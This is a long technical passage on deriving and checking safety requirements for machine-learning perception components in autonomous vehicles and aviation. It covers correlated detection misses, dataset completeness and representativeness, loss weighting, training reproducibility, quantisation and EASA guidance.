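| How the misses fall | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00001 |
| One pedestrian in ten is hard to see, and the detector misses that person in 82% of frames and everyone else in 2% | 0.037 |
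| Always together | 0.1 |

All three detectors have the same miss rate per frame, yet the last fails 10,000 times as often as the first. In the middle row, a modest group of hard-to-see people is enough to bring the risk within a factor of three of the worst case. A requirement of 90 per cent of frames, like the one at the start of this section, therefore does almost nothing to establish safety unless it comes with a claim about correlation.

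Missed detections cluster in practice. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and gives the example of a distant black car that absorbs a lidar's laser pulses. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75 per cent. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

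A better requirement therefore limits runs of misses. The longest run it can allow depends on the rest of the system. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Developers who still want a per-frame figure need what *The missing link* (2021) calls a linking expression, a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula may have to differ between operating conditions, since fog might make misses cluster in a way that darkness doesn't. Somebody also has to justify the formula with evidence, like any other assumption about the world.

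### Keeping a car in its lane

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a longer chain for a function that keeps a car centred in its lane on an American highway. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker works out the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

One approach begins with a conventional requirement: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker. This requirement doesn't limit how often or how badly the detector may be wrong. The approach instead uses a template with slots for the context, the condition, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of frames, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. The resulting requirements range from those for the whole car to those for the model.

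| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below $10^{-8}$ per hour |
| Perception | The error in sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames; the tracker extrapolates from old detections for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Learned component | Limits on position error, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
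| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues link every model requirement to the component requirements above it and to the paragraph that justifies the step between them. Some of these steps are weak, and a reviewer can look for them by following the links.

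The accuracy figure starts from a limit of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ on the probability that the detector fails in 143 consecutive frames. To allow for correlation, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the probability of failure grows by 5 per cent with each frame. This gives a limit of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of 0.973. If failures were independent, the limit would be about 0.86, so a detector that was wrong in most frames could pass. If failures always occurred together, it would be $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The limit per frame therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate, for which the study gives no measurement. The assumed rate also can't hold for all 143 frames, because a probability that starts at 0.027 and grows by 5 per cent a frame passes 1 after about 75 frames.

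A related limit, on runs of 94 frames without a detection, seems to be based on the opposite assumption, that frames are independent. The study allows such frames at a rate of 0.798, so if they are independent, the probability of 94 in a row is $0.798^{94}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-10}$.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits four times as many failures. They cite safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but give no calculation. The position requirement has a simpler fault. It limits the mean squared error, which is measured in square metres, to 0.66. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

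The written chain is still useful because it lets people outside the project see that the 0.889 accuracy target rests on a judgement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues treat robustness as ordinary performance repeated across the operational design domain. They begin with one part of that domain, such as sunny weather, then add rain and other variations until the parts cover everything relevant to the model. Engineers leave out features that don't affect the model, perhaps air temperature, but record each omission so that a reviewer can question it.

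The consequences of an error also depend on the situation. Failing to detect a pedestrian may be harmless if the person is on the pavement but fatal if they are in the car's path. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) accounts for this by multiplying the share of driving time in each speed range by the chance of a potentially dangerous situation at that speed. For its highway data, these products sum to about 0.2, so if misses are equally likely at any moment, roughly one in five happens in a potentially dangerous situation. That assumption is doubtful, as the model's developers partly concede, because a car needs to see further ahead at higher speeds, so failing to detect distant objects begins to matter.

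### Requirements first, or experiments first?

All these derivations assume that people can write requirements before they have a model. *Machine learning with requirements* turns this into a general programme, which it calls the pyramid model, where requirements come first and shape every later stage. They determine which data the team collects, and annotation software can reject labels that break a rule. Developers can build the rules into the model's structure or add a penalty for breaking them to the loss function. Testers check each rule, and the team decides which ones must continue to hold after release. Part of the argument for this order is that a team that discovers a missing requirement during testing may have to redo work, starting with the data. The manifesto accepts that requirements will change along the way.

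Many practitioners doubt that the work can go in this order. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that breaking requirements down through the V-model would fail because written requirements can't capture how an autonomous vehicle should behave. Instead, the team would start with a rough set and then "learn through testing". Another interviewee described clients who ask for a precise accuracy that their own data make impossible to achieve. One of the four data scientists Vogelsang and Borg interviewed, who had over 20 years' experience, said of specifying requirements for data: "You could try, but it won't help". Vogelsang and Borg also cite a survey in which engineers reported that nobody can estimate the achievable accuracy beforehand. In that case, a customer can't agree on a specification at the start and simply inspect the result at the end.

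The evidence from the interviews is mixed. The same data scientist said that a project needs clear requirements to succeed, above all a specified measure of performance. Habibullah and colleagues also spoke to an engineer who starts from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and divides it among the parts of the system, much as Pai does. Others could work out roughly how accurate a model had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw the boxes. So the conventional method seems to work as far as the learned component but fail somewhere inside it.

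Experimenting first also causes problems. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly in the car industry. They conclude that models and sensors change faster than the documents, so the written requirements eventually no longer describe what the system does, and testing falls behind. In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) drew on interviews with 11 developers and scientists and found that the V-model takes extra effort but suits some of their common problems, such as unclear responsibility for testing the whole system. These groups are small and were partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and no study compared the safety of products built in the two ways.

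Still, the two sides are mostly talking about different requirements. No one can know in advance whether a detector will reach 90 per cent, which conditions will make it fail or how its misses will cluster. Experiments can show these things, but not how many missed signs are acceptable. Pai's 0.0002 comes from the harm a failure could do, so it doesn't depend on how well the model performs. If the detector falls short, the team can add a second sensor, lower the taxiing speed or shrink the operational design domain, but moving the threshold to match the model's score would turn the requirement into a description of the model.

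## When is a dataset good enough to carry requirements?

Nobody can check that a detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians by day, at night and in rain without images of all those conditions. Engineers therefore turn part of each requirement on the model into data requirements, which are checkable demands on a dataset. For the pedestrian detector they might include these (the numbers are invented):

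- DR-1: the test set shows at least 500 pedestrians in each combination of weather and light.
- DR-2: two annotators label every test image independently, and a third settles their disagreements.
- DR-3: no street filmed for the training set appears in the test set.

How strict data requirements need to be depends on the use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) uses fitness for purpose as its standard for data and recommends particular care over origin and representativeness in high-risk uses. Most data requirements concern one of seven properties.

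| Property | What it demands | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The inputs contain the information needed to get the answer | Look for examples with near-identical inputs and different correct labels |
| Completeness | The data cover the whole operational design domain | Divide the domain into conditions and count the examples in each |
| Representativeness | Each condition is about as common in the data as in operation | Compare the counts with independent records of real use |
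| Balance | No class or condition is so rare that training neglects it | Compare counts, then error rates, across classes and conditions |
| Label accuracy | The labels are right | Have other annotators relabel a random sample |
| Independence of the splits | Test examples share no source with training examples | Split by journey, place or patient, then search for near-copies |
| Known origin | Records show where each example came from and who changed it | Pick examples at random and follow them back to the original recording |

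Banks and Ashmore's drone data failed on relevance because the four sensor readings couldn't always distinguish a smooth landing from flight. Independence between training and test data is easy to lose by accident. If a team splits the frames of a video at random between the two sets, the training set will contain frames taken a fraction of a second before those in the test set, and a model can score well by memorizing them.

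Completeness and representativeness cause the most trouble. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. It uses EASA's definitions, which are close to those in the table, but much of the literature defines completeness as the absence of missing values. A spreadsheet with no blank cells could be complete in that sense even if it contained no observations made at night.

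### Covering the domain or mirroring it

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in one of every 10,000 images of ordinary traffic (again an invented figure). A representative test set of 100,000 images then contains about ten such cases. If the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in all the other images, its overall miss rate barely depends on this most important case, rising only from 2.00 per cent if it finds all ten children to 2.01 per cent if it misses every one.

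The team could instead build a set of 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with a child running out. This is enough to show that the detector misses, say, 30 per cent of the children. But the overall miss rate on the new set, 4.8 per cent, does not apply to any real street.

For test data there is a way around this, which is to measure each condition separately and then weight the results by how common the conditions are:

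$$m = \sum_c p_c\, m_c$$

Here $m_c$ is the miss rate in condition $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of that condition in real traffic. In the example, $0.0001 \times 0.30 + 0.9999 \times 0.02$ gives 2.003 per cent. The enriched set supplies the miss rates, and the shares can come from traffic records that nobody has to label for training. But the shares are hard to get, and the MLEAP consortium names the lack of reliable information about how often things happen in operation as a major obstacle to assessing a dataset. Weighting the score also leaves open what data to train on. A model trained on the enriched images may mistake shadows for running children, causing the vehicle to brake.

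In MLEAP's air-traffic radio dataset, for example, women spoke in about half of the controllers' recordings. The consortium rated this representation as inadequate because its reference figure for women among controllers worldwide was 20 per cent. But a developer who wants the system to understand women as reliably as men has good reason to keep the extra recordings of women. A separate search for rare combinations found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, a gap that can't be seen from the overall share of women.

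The reference population can be a matter of choice. For a French system that compares a suspect's voice with a recording, the consortium considered the general population and the prison population. It chose the general population because matching the prison population could build discrimination into the system.

### Counting combinations

To check completeness, engineers need a list of conditions. If the pedestrian detector's domain has five kinds of weather, four of light, six of road and eight distance bands, there are

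$$5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 8 = 960$$

combinations. Filming all of them is expensive, so testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. There are 194 such pairs. Each example contains six of them, so the number of examples can be far below 960. It can't be below 48, because each of the $6 \times 8$ pairs of road and distance needs an example of its own. With careful selection, 48 are also enough.

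Those 48 examples leave 912 of the 960 combinations untested. For instance, the set might include fog at night with a pedestrian 5 metres away, fog by day with one at 75 metres, and a clear night with one at 75 metres. These examples cover every pair of fog, night and 75 metres, but the set could still lack a pedestrian at 75 metres in fog at night, when fog, darkness and the pedestrian's small size in the image coincide. Each example contains only four triples, so 48 examples cover at most 192 of the 712 possible triples. Covering them all takes at least 240 examples.

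A combination also counts as covered after one example, but one image is too few to estimate a detection rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of pedestrians in one combination, a team needs 29 independent images without a miss, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. All 960 combinations would need 27,840 images.

The result also depends on who divides up the domain. In MLEAP's data for a drone collision-avoidance system, the researchers sorted the distance between two aircraft into four classes of risk. Almost 95 per cent of the examples were "safe", meaning more than 2,000 feet apart, and none were "average risk", from 1,001 to 2,000 feet. The researchers concluded that the problem was their classes rather than the data, but they left the classes unchanged because experts in the system's use should define them, and redrawing them to suit the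 data would defeat the purpose of the check.

### Fog on the line

In conventional testing, a good test case is one likely to reveal a defect. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply this idea to test data in four steps:

1. The team picks a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage, and identifies the kind of defect it could expose.
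2. It measures the test set and adds examples until the measure reaches its target.
3. It runs the model on the new examples. A lower score means that they have exposed a weakness.
4. It repeats the process with another measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a model that marks the railway track in images taken from trains and trams. The test images contained all but two of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.7 per cent. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this figure did not reflect how the model would perform in fog. When they added artificial fog to every test image, the average overlap between the model's regions and the correct ones fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent.

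The other trial used a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. The model missed 3.3 per cent of the stop signs at first and 32.6 per cent after Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images. They also altered images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the original test set had not produced, and the model missed 98.3 per cent of the stop signs in those images.

That last figure points to a flaw in the third step. An image can lower the score either because it shows a real danger or because it no longer looks much like anything a camera would record, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Sahu and Carlan accept that developers must check whether an artificial disturbance could occur in the operational design domain. Their process is a good way to look for weaknesses, but because the test set is assembled to make the model fail, the team can't use it to estimate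 how often the model will fail on the road unless they weight the results as above.

### Synthetic data

The fog and snow were synthetic. Sahu and Carlan recommend collecting real images, on a test track or in operation, but used synthetic ones because they lacked the resources. They leave open whether synthetic images can replace real ones in a test set.

A simulator can supply scenes too dangerous to film, and it records exactly where each pedestrian is, so nobody has to label the images by hand. But testing with synthetic images assumes that the model will respond to them as it would to the real scenes. If that assumption is false, the test is worthless even when every label is correct.

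A failure in artificial snow is still useful, because it gives the team a reason to film real snow. A pass is weaker evidence, because it supports the requirement only if someone has shown that artificial snow is at least as difficult for the model as real snow. To check this, the team can film a modest number of signs in real snow, add artificial snow to clear images of the same signs, and compare which ones the model misses. Equal numbers of misses aren't enough, since the model might fail on different signs for different reasons.

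Synthetic data need their own requirements, tests and records, just as software does. The records should include the generator's version and settings, as well as the original image from which each altered image was made. Without a record of the original, a variant of a training image can end up in the test set.

MLEAP's photographs of aircraft damage show how easily generated images can make a dataset look more complete without adding new cases of damage. There were only 37 images of lightning strikes, so the researchers generated 20 variants of each, as well as five of each dent. They then used principal component analysis to plot the images along their two main directions of variation. The strikes filled the space much more evenly, which EASA's report treats as a sign of better completeness. The dents had moved away from the pattern of the originals, which could mean that they were less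 representative. A second method, which measures the information in each image, suggested that the variants mostly redistributed existing information.

### Wrong labels

Even carefully maintained test sets contain wrong labels. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined ten of the most widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag labels that differed from a trained model's confident predictions, then asked people to review the flagged examples. The reviewers confirmed that about half were mislabelled. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers had used to compare models for a decade.

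Error rates of this size can make a strict requirement impossible to check. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' work, more than 99.5 per cent of the lane markings the model reports must be real. If the annotators missed one real marking in a hundred, a perfect model would still report all hundred, but the unlabelled one would count as an error, so the model would score 99 per cent and fail.

Later experience suggests that software can't do the checking alone. MLEAP's researchers ran Cleanlab, a tool based on the same approach, on the aircraft photographs. It flagged three labels, but inspection showed that all three labels were right and the model was wrong. The trial wasn't a fair test, because there were too few test images to be informative, so the researchers also ran the tool on images used to train the model, where the model's confidence means little. The proper procedure is to train several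 models, each on part of the data, and use each one to check the part it wasn't trained on. The MLEAP team couldn't retrain its model, and concluded that developers must plan such checks before training begins.

### What MLEAP concluded about data

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, a summary of the project, identify more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as the model's structure and the performance it has to reach. They reviewed over 80 publications and tools, tried the most promising on small or familiar datasets, and then applied those that worked to the aviation data. (The project also studied generalisation and robustness, which concern the trained model.)

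No method measured the effect of even a few of these factors separately. Many were designed for data quality in general, and several worked for only one kind of data. Principal component analysis was useful for photographs but not for speech, and searching for rare combinations requires descriptive labels, such as a speaker's accent, that the photographs largely lacked. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining expert judgement with several methods, some applied before training and some after. The team uses the operational design domain to decide what to collect, then uses the trained model's errors to find where the data are sparse.

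Some of the aviation results are too weak to support even cautious conclusions. The lightning-strike dataset had 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing. The project's target for finding damage was 95 per cent. If each test image shows one strike, a detector that finds only two-thirds of strikes would still find all three about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also examined which parts of the network responded to this test set and took the result as a hint that the data were representative, but three images are too few to support that.

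The consortium judges that data quality management has reached only a low degree of maturity. As a reasonable first step, it proposes that developers document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which methods they used and why, so that experts can judge whether this is enough. This is less demanding than the seven checks that DO-178C applies to low-level requirements, but developers could do it now.

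### What practitioners find difficult

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, asked practitioners what makes these specifications hard to write. A runtime monitor is software that watches a model in operation and reacts when the model's inputs or outputs look unreliable. Training data and monitors belong together because engineers can also use a requirement on the data, such as a minimum brightness, to decide when the monitor should raise an alarm.

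The study consists of ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Eight interviewees worked in industry, at companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industrial experience. The researchers discussed the themes they found with a group of 13 people, three of whom they had also interviewed. They identified 17 challenges in six groups.

| Group of challenges | Concerns | Example |
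|---|---|---|
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Data and monitors | Nobody has a good measure of variety |
| Unclear design domain | Data | The domain depends on the data available |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Data and monitors | No guidance on software that fails at some rate |
| Lack of explainability | Monitors | A supplier won't reveal how the model works |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Monitors | It is unclear what a confidence score means |
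| Overhead of monitoring | Monitors | The car has little computing power to spare |

Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements on variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A list of conditions with a count for each would answer both questions. Four interviewees said their companies had no guidelines for selecting data, and people often chose it out of habit.

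Where data requirements are weak, companies tend to rely on monitors for safety. One person interviewed by Heyn and colleagues objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Another said that a monitor used as a second opinion also rejects some correct detections. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which would place stricter demands on the training data but could allow a simpler monitor. They also recommend that suppliers be less secretive.

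Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and company contacts helped choose the interviewees. But the findings fit those of MLEAP, whose researchers also found no ready-made method for writing data requirements before collection begins.

Narrowing the design domain to fit the available data can be a sensible remedy for gaps in a dataset, even though the domain is supposed to determine what data the team collects. MLEAP examined a set of photographs for a weeding robot. The photographs covered four plant species, whereas a survey of spreading weeds in Europe listed 281. MLEAP suggested that developers could use the photographs as they were if they limited the robot to the plants that the data represented well. The robot would then have to recognise when a plant was not one of those, and testing that ability requires images of the excluded plants.

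## What do the training procedure and the choice of model decide?

A team can meet every data requirement and still not know how its detector will behave, because many different functions fit the same images. With a large network, the training images do little to determine which of these functions is learned. Kuwajima and colleagues mention that a deep network can fit a training set even when its labels are random. A close fit to the training images is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will behave on other images, which also depends on the learning engine.

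In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to set requirements for the learning engine in their plans. These requirements must cover several design decisions: the choice of model and training algorithm, the link between the loss function and the performance measures, the method for initializing the weights, and the hardware and software used for training.

| Part | What it decides | Example from a pedestrian detector |
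|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Which functions training can reach | A model that receives one image at a time can't use movement |
| Loss function | Which errors matter most | A missed pedestrian costs five times as much as a false alarm |
| Settings | How closely the model follows individual examples | Training stops before the model memorizes particular streets |
| Random seeds | Which of many equally good models the team gets | Two models have the same score, but one fails in snow |
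| Software and hardware | How the computer orders and rounds its sums | The same recipe gives different weights on another processor |

### Structure and settings

Suppose a camera takes images 1,920 pixels wide that cover 60 degrees. An adult 1.7 metres tall and 75 metres away spans 1.3 degrees, or about 40 pixels. If a developer shrinks the images to a width of 640 pixels to save computing time, the adult spans only about 14 pixels. If that is too few to recognise a person, no amount of training data will help. The developer has shortened the detector's range, and the only record of the decision may be a line of code that resizes images.

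Training settings have less visible effects. Many developers penalise large weights, which favours smoother functions and stops the model from fitting every oddity in the data. If only 20 of 100,000 training images show a wheelchair user, a strong penalty can also stop the model from learning from those 20.

Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error of a model too simple for its task, and variance, how much the result changes with the training examples. EASA wants developers to consider this trade-off when they choose a type of model. It accepts a simpler model with more bias if it reaches the required performance, because simple models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

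### The price of a missed pedestrian

The loss function sets a price on each kind of error. Suppose the detector examines one region of an image at a time and outputs a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and the car reacts when $q$ is at least 0.5. With $y = 1$ for a region that contains a pedestrian and $y = 0$ for any other, a common loss is

$$L = -\big[\,k\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\big].$$

The weight $k$ is the cost of a missed pedestrian relative to a false alarm. Now take a group of regions that look alike to the detector, and let $p$ be the share of them that contain a pedestrian. The average loss over the group is smallest when

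$$q = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p},$$

which reaches 0.5 at $p = 1/(k+1)$. A model that learns these shares perfectly therefore makes the car react to regions where the chance of a pedestrian is at least one in two if $k = 1$, one in six if $k = 5$, and one in 21 if $k = 20$.

A hypothetical set of 10,000 regions illustrates the consequences. It contains 1,000 clear figures (900 of them pedestrians), 1,000 half-hidden figures (300 pedestrians), 1,000 dark upright shapes (100 pedestrians) and 7,000 stretches of seemingly empty road (70 pedestrians).

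| Weight $k$ | The car reacts to | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear figures | 470 | 100 |
| 5 | Clear and half-hidden figures | 170 | 800 |
| 20 | Clear figures, half-hidden figures and dark shapes | 70 | 1,700 |

In PyTorch, the developer makes this choice in one line:

```
loss_fn = torch.nn.BCEWithLogitsLoss(pos_weight=torch.tensor(5.0))
```

Changing the number from 5 to 20 means 100 fewer missed pedestrians and 900 more false alarms, any of which might make the car brake unnecessarily. Choosing the number is a safety decision, so the number should come from the hazard analysis.

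Developers often set the relative weight of the two errors to correct for class imbalance. Pedestrians are rare in this example, and a standard remedy is to weight the rare class by the ratio between the two classes, here 8,630 to 1,370, or about 6.3. A developer who does this may only want to improve training, but has also decided that one missed pedestrian is as bad as 6.3 false alarms. If the team later adds images of empty road and recalculates the ratio, the relative weight of the two errors changes too.

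Two people can also apply the same preference twice. Suppose one sets $k = 5$, and another, who doesn't know this, lowers the car's threshold from 0.5 to 1/6 so that missed pedestrians count five times as much. The car then reacts whenever $p$ is at least 1/26, as if a miss were 25 times as bad as a false alarm. In the example, false alarms rise from 800 to 1,700.

This formula leaves out some requirements. It adds up errors in single images, so nine misses in a row add as much to the total as nine misses spread over an hour, although only the misses in a row could make a tracker lose a stopped car.

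### Equal scores, different models

Random seeds set a model's initial weights and the order in which training uses the examples. Nobody has a safety reason to prefer one seed to another, but the choice can substantially affect accuracy on degraded images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet50, trained on ImageNet with only the seed changed. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

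D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this in models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models with nearly equal test results differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen published a starker result the same year. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

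Later work narrowed the problem. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that accuracy on new kinds of data often rose almost in a straight line with accuracy on the original kind. Where this holds, the model with the higher ordinary test score will usually do better on the new data too. The relationship was weaker for some artificial disturbances and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Keller Jordan reported in 2024 that much of the variation in test scores between seeds arises because test sets are finite, so the best seed's higher score is mostly due to chance on those particular images.

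A development team can check for underspecification by training perhaps ten copies of the detector that differ only in the seed and comparing them in each condition of the operational design domain. If the copies agree on clear days but disagree in snow, the data and training procedure have not determined how the detector behaves in snow. The team can then collect snowy images or change the model's structure. It can also pick the copy that does best in snow, but the images used to choose it become validation data, and the final test needs new ones.

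### Repeating a training run

EASA has one objective for the reproducibility of training and another for its stability. Roughly, training is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, and stable if changing it slightly gives a similar one. The changes to consider include replaced examples, noise, wrong labels and random starting weights. For reproducibility, EASA doesn't require identical weights, and it suggests methods such as training on repeatedly resampled data to estimate how much the results vary.

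Repeating a training run with the same data and settings can produce different weights, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the order can change between runs, which changes the rounding. Hung Viet Pham and colleagues reported in 2020 that such implementation details alone could shift accuracy by up to 2.9 per cent between otherwise identical runs, and by up to 52.4 per cent for a single class. Developers can force the processor to use a fixed order, but this slows training. Donglin Zhuang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured extra training time of up to 746 per cent on one type of processor.

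A team that has stored the weights doesn't need to repeat the training to get its model back, but being able to repeat it is useful when something goes wrong. If the detector misses cyclists at dusk and the team suspects a batch of wrong labels, it can correct the labels, train again and see whether the misses disappear. If repeat runs already differ from one another by several points, the team has to train many copies with each set of labels to tell whether the labels or the rounding made the difference.

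### Which tools need qualification?

None of the training software goes into the product. EASA therefore prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed inference model, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

In aviation, developers must qualify a tool, by producing evidence that it does its job reliably, when it replaces or automates some of their work and nobody checks its output. EASA (2026) applied this principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if somebody verifies its output fully and independently, but one that people rely on without such checks needs it to a degree that matches the risk. EASA also asks developers to document any safety claim that depends on the training environment having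 worked correctly, which it calls the credit they seek, and to qualify the environment accordingly.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether the test would expose its errors. Suppose the training software calculates some weight updates wrongly. The detector comes out worse than it should, but the test measures the weights as they are, so the damage shows up as a low score. The training software may therefore need no qualification. Now suppose the script that splits the data puts copies of some test images into the training set. The detector's score goes up, and nothing in the test results shows why. The script therefore needs either qualification or an independent check for duplicates. The program that calculates the score also needs either qualification or an independent check.

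According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft aviation standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will be used in flight. This concern is reasonable, because even perfect training records can't show that the weights are good. But the 50 copies of ResNet50 are a reason to examine the training too. Evaluating the finished model reveals its weaknesses only in the conditions tested, and comparing several training runs can suggest other conditions to test. In practice the FAA receives both kinds of evidence. When Collins Aerospace applied for approval of a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, its submission described the training procedure, including the tools and the choice of parameters.

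### From the training computer to the product

The computer in a car or an aircraft is usually much smaller than the one used for training, so developers have to transform the model. They first freeze it, which turns the weights into constants and removes everything needed only for training. They then convert it to a format the target computer can read. They often also make it smaller or faster through pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

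Pruning and quantisation can alter a model's behaviour, so EASA requires developers to assess them as part of training and to test the result. During the later implementation stage, EASA allows only changes that keep the model's behaviour the same within agreed tolerances, such as a faster way of doing the same multiplications.

Quantisation can change a detector's answer. Suppose the detector's last step adds up 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, each multiplied by an input of 1, and turns the sum $s$ into the output $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If each weight has 8 bits, the available values lie about 0.008 apart. The rounding errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.07 in the sum. For a half-hidden pedestrian with $s = 0.05$, the original output is 0.512 and the car reacts. If rounding lowers the sum by 0.07, the output drops to 0.495 and the car fails to react.

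The overall score may not reveal such changes. On 5,000 images, a converted detector might miss 40 pedestrians that the original found and find 40 that the original missed. The two versions would have the same score, but the new misses might all be on rainy nights. Sara Hooker and colleagues saw something similar when they pruned image classifiers in 2019. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but pruning mainly worsened predictions on a small group of images. Developers should therefore compare the two versions image by image.

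The converted model's speed also affects the probability of failure. In Pai's derivation for the runway-sign detector, the system processes 12 images in the time available and fails if the detector misses more than half of them. If the converted model had the same weights but ran at half the speed, it would process only six. With the same miss rate of 10 per cent per image, and still assuming independent misses, the probability of failure would rise from about 0.00005 to 0.0013, more than six times the allowance of 0.0002.

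EASA therefore asks developers to list the properties that the transformation must preserve and to verify that it does. Developers must repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the inference model. They must also analyse differences between the training and target platforms, such as different mathematical libraries, unless they do all the verification on the target platform. The existing guidance for aircraft hardware also doesn't account for some features of graphics processors and other AI accelerators, including complex interference between tasks and variable timing.

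Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers have to assess the model's fidelity after integration, because they can't establish it by checking software and hardware items one at a time. For instance, if a processor runs some layers and an accelerator runs the others, each may meet its own requirements, but neither computes the whole function.

### Models trained by someone else

Everything so far assumes that the developer controls how the model is trained. Many teams instead take a network that another organisation has trained on a large general dataset and train it further on their own examples, which is called transfer learning. EASA explains that this works for images because the early layers learn general features, such as edges and colours, that are useful for many tasks, while the last layers learn the particular task. Other teams use a bought or freely available model unchanged.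 In either case, the developer of the safety-critical software may never see the original training data, loss function or settings.

EASA's 2024 guidance adjusts its demands to the situation.

| What EASA asks for | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained, then trained further | Used as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence of reproducible, stable training | Yes | Yes | From the supplier's documents if they suffice, otherwise from the developer |
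| Datasets | Training, validation and test | Training, validation and test | Test only |
| Analysis of functions the product won't use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Performance on independent test data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these demands are difficult to meet. If the supplier's documents are inadequate, the developer must provide evidence about the training without having the data or the details of the training procedure. EASA also wants developers to deactivate unused functions. In a conventional program, they can remove or disable the code for those functions. If a general detector recognises 80 kinds of object, a team that needs only pedestrians can suppress the other 79 outputs. This hides the unused functions without removing them, because the layers that produce those outputs also recognise pedestrians.

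In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the guidance, which adds further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. This seems a realistic compromise, because if nobody outside the supplier can examine the training, the only remaining safeguards are testing the model and keeping it out of functions whose failure could kill people.

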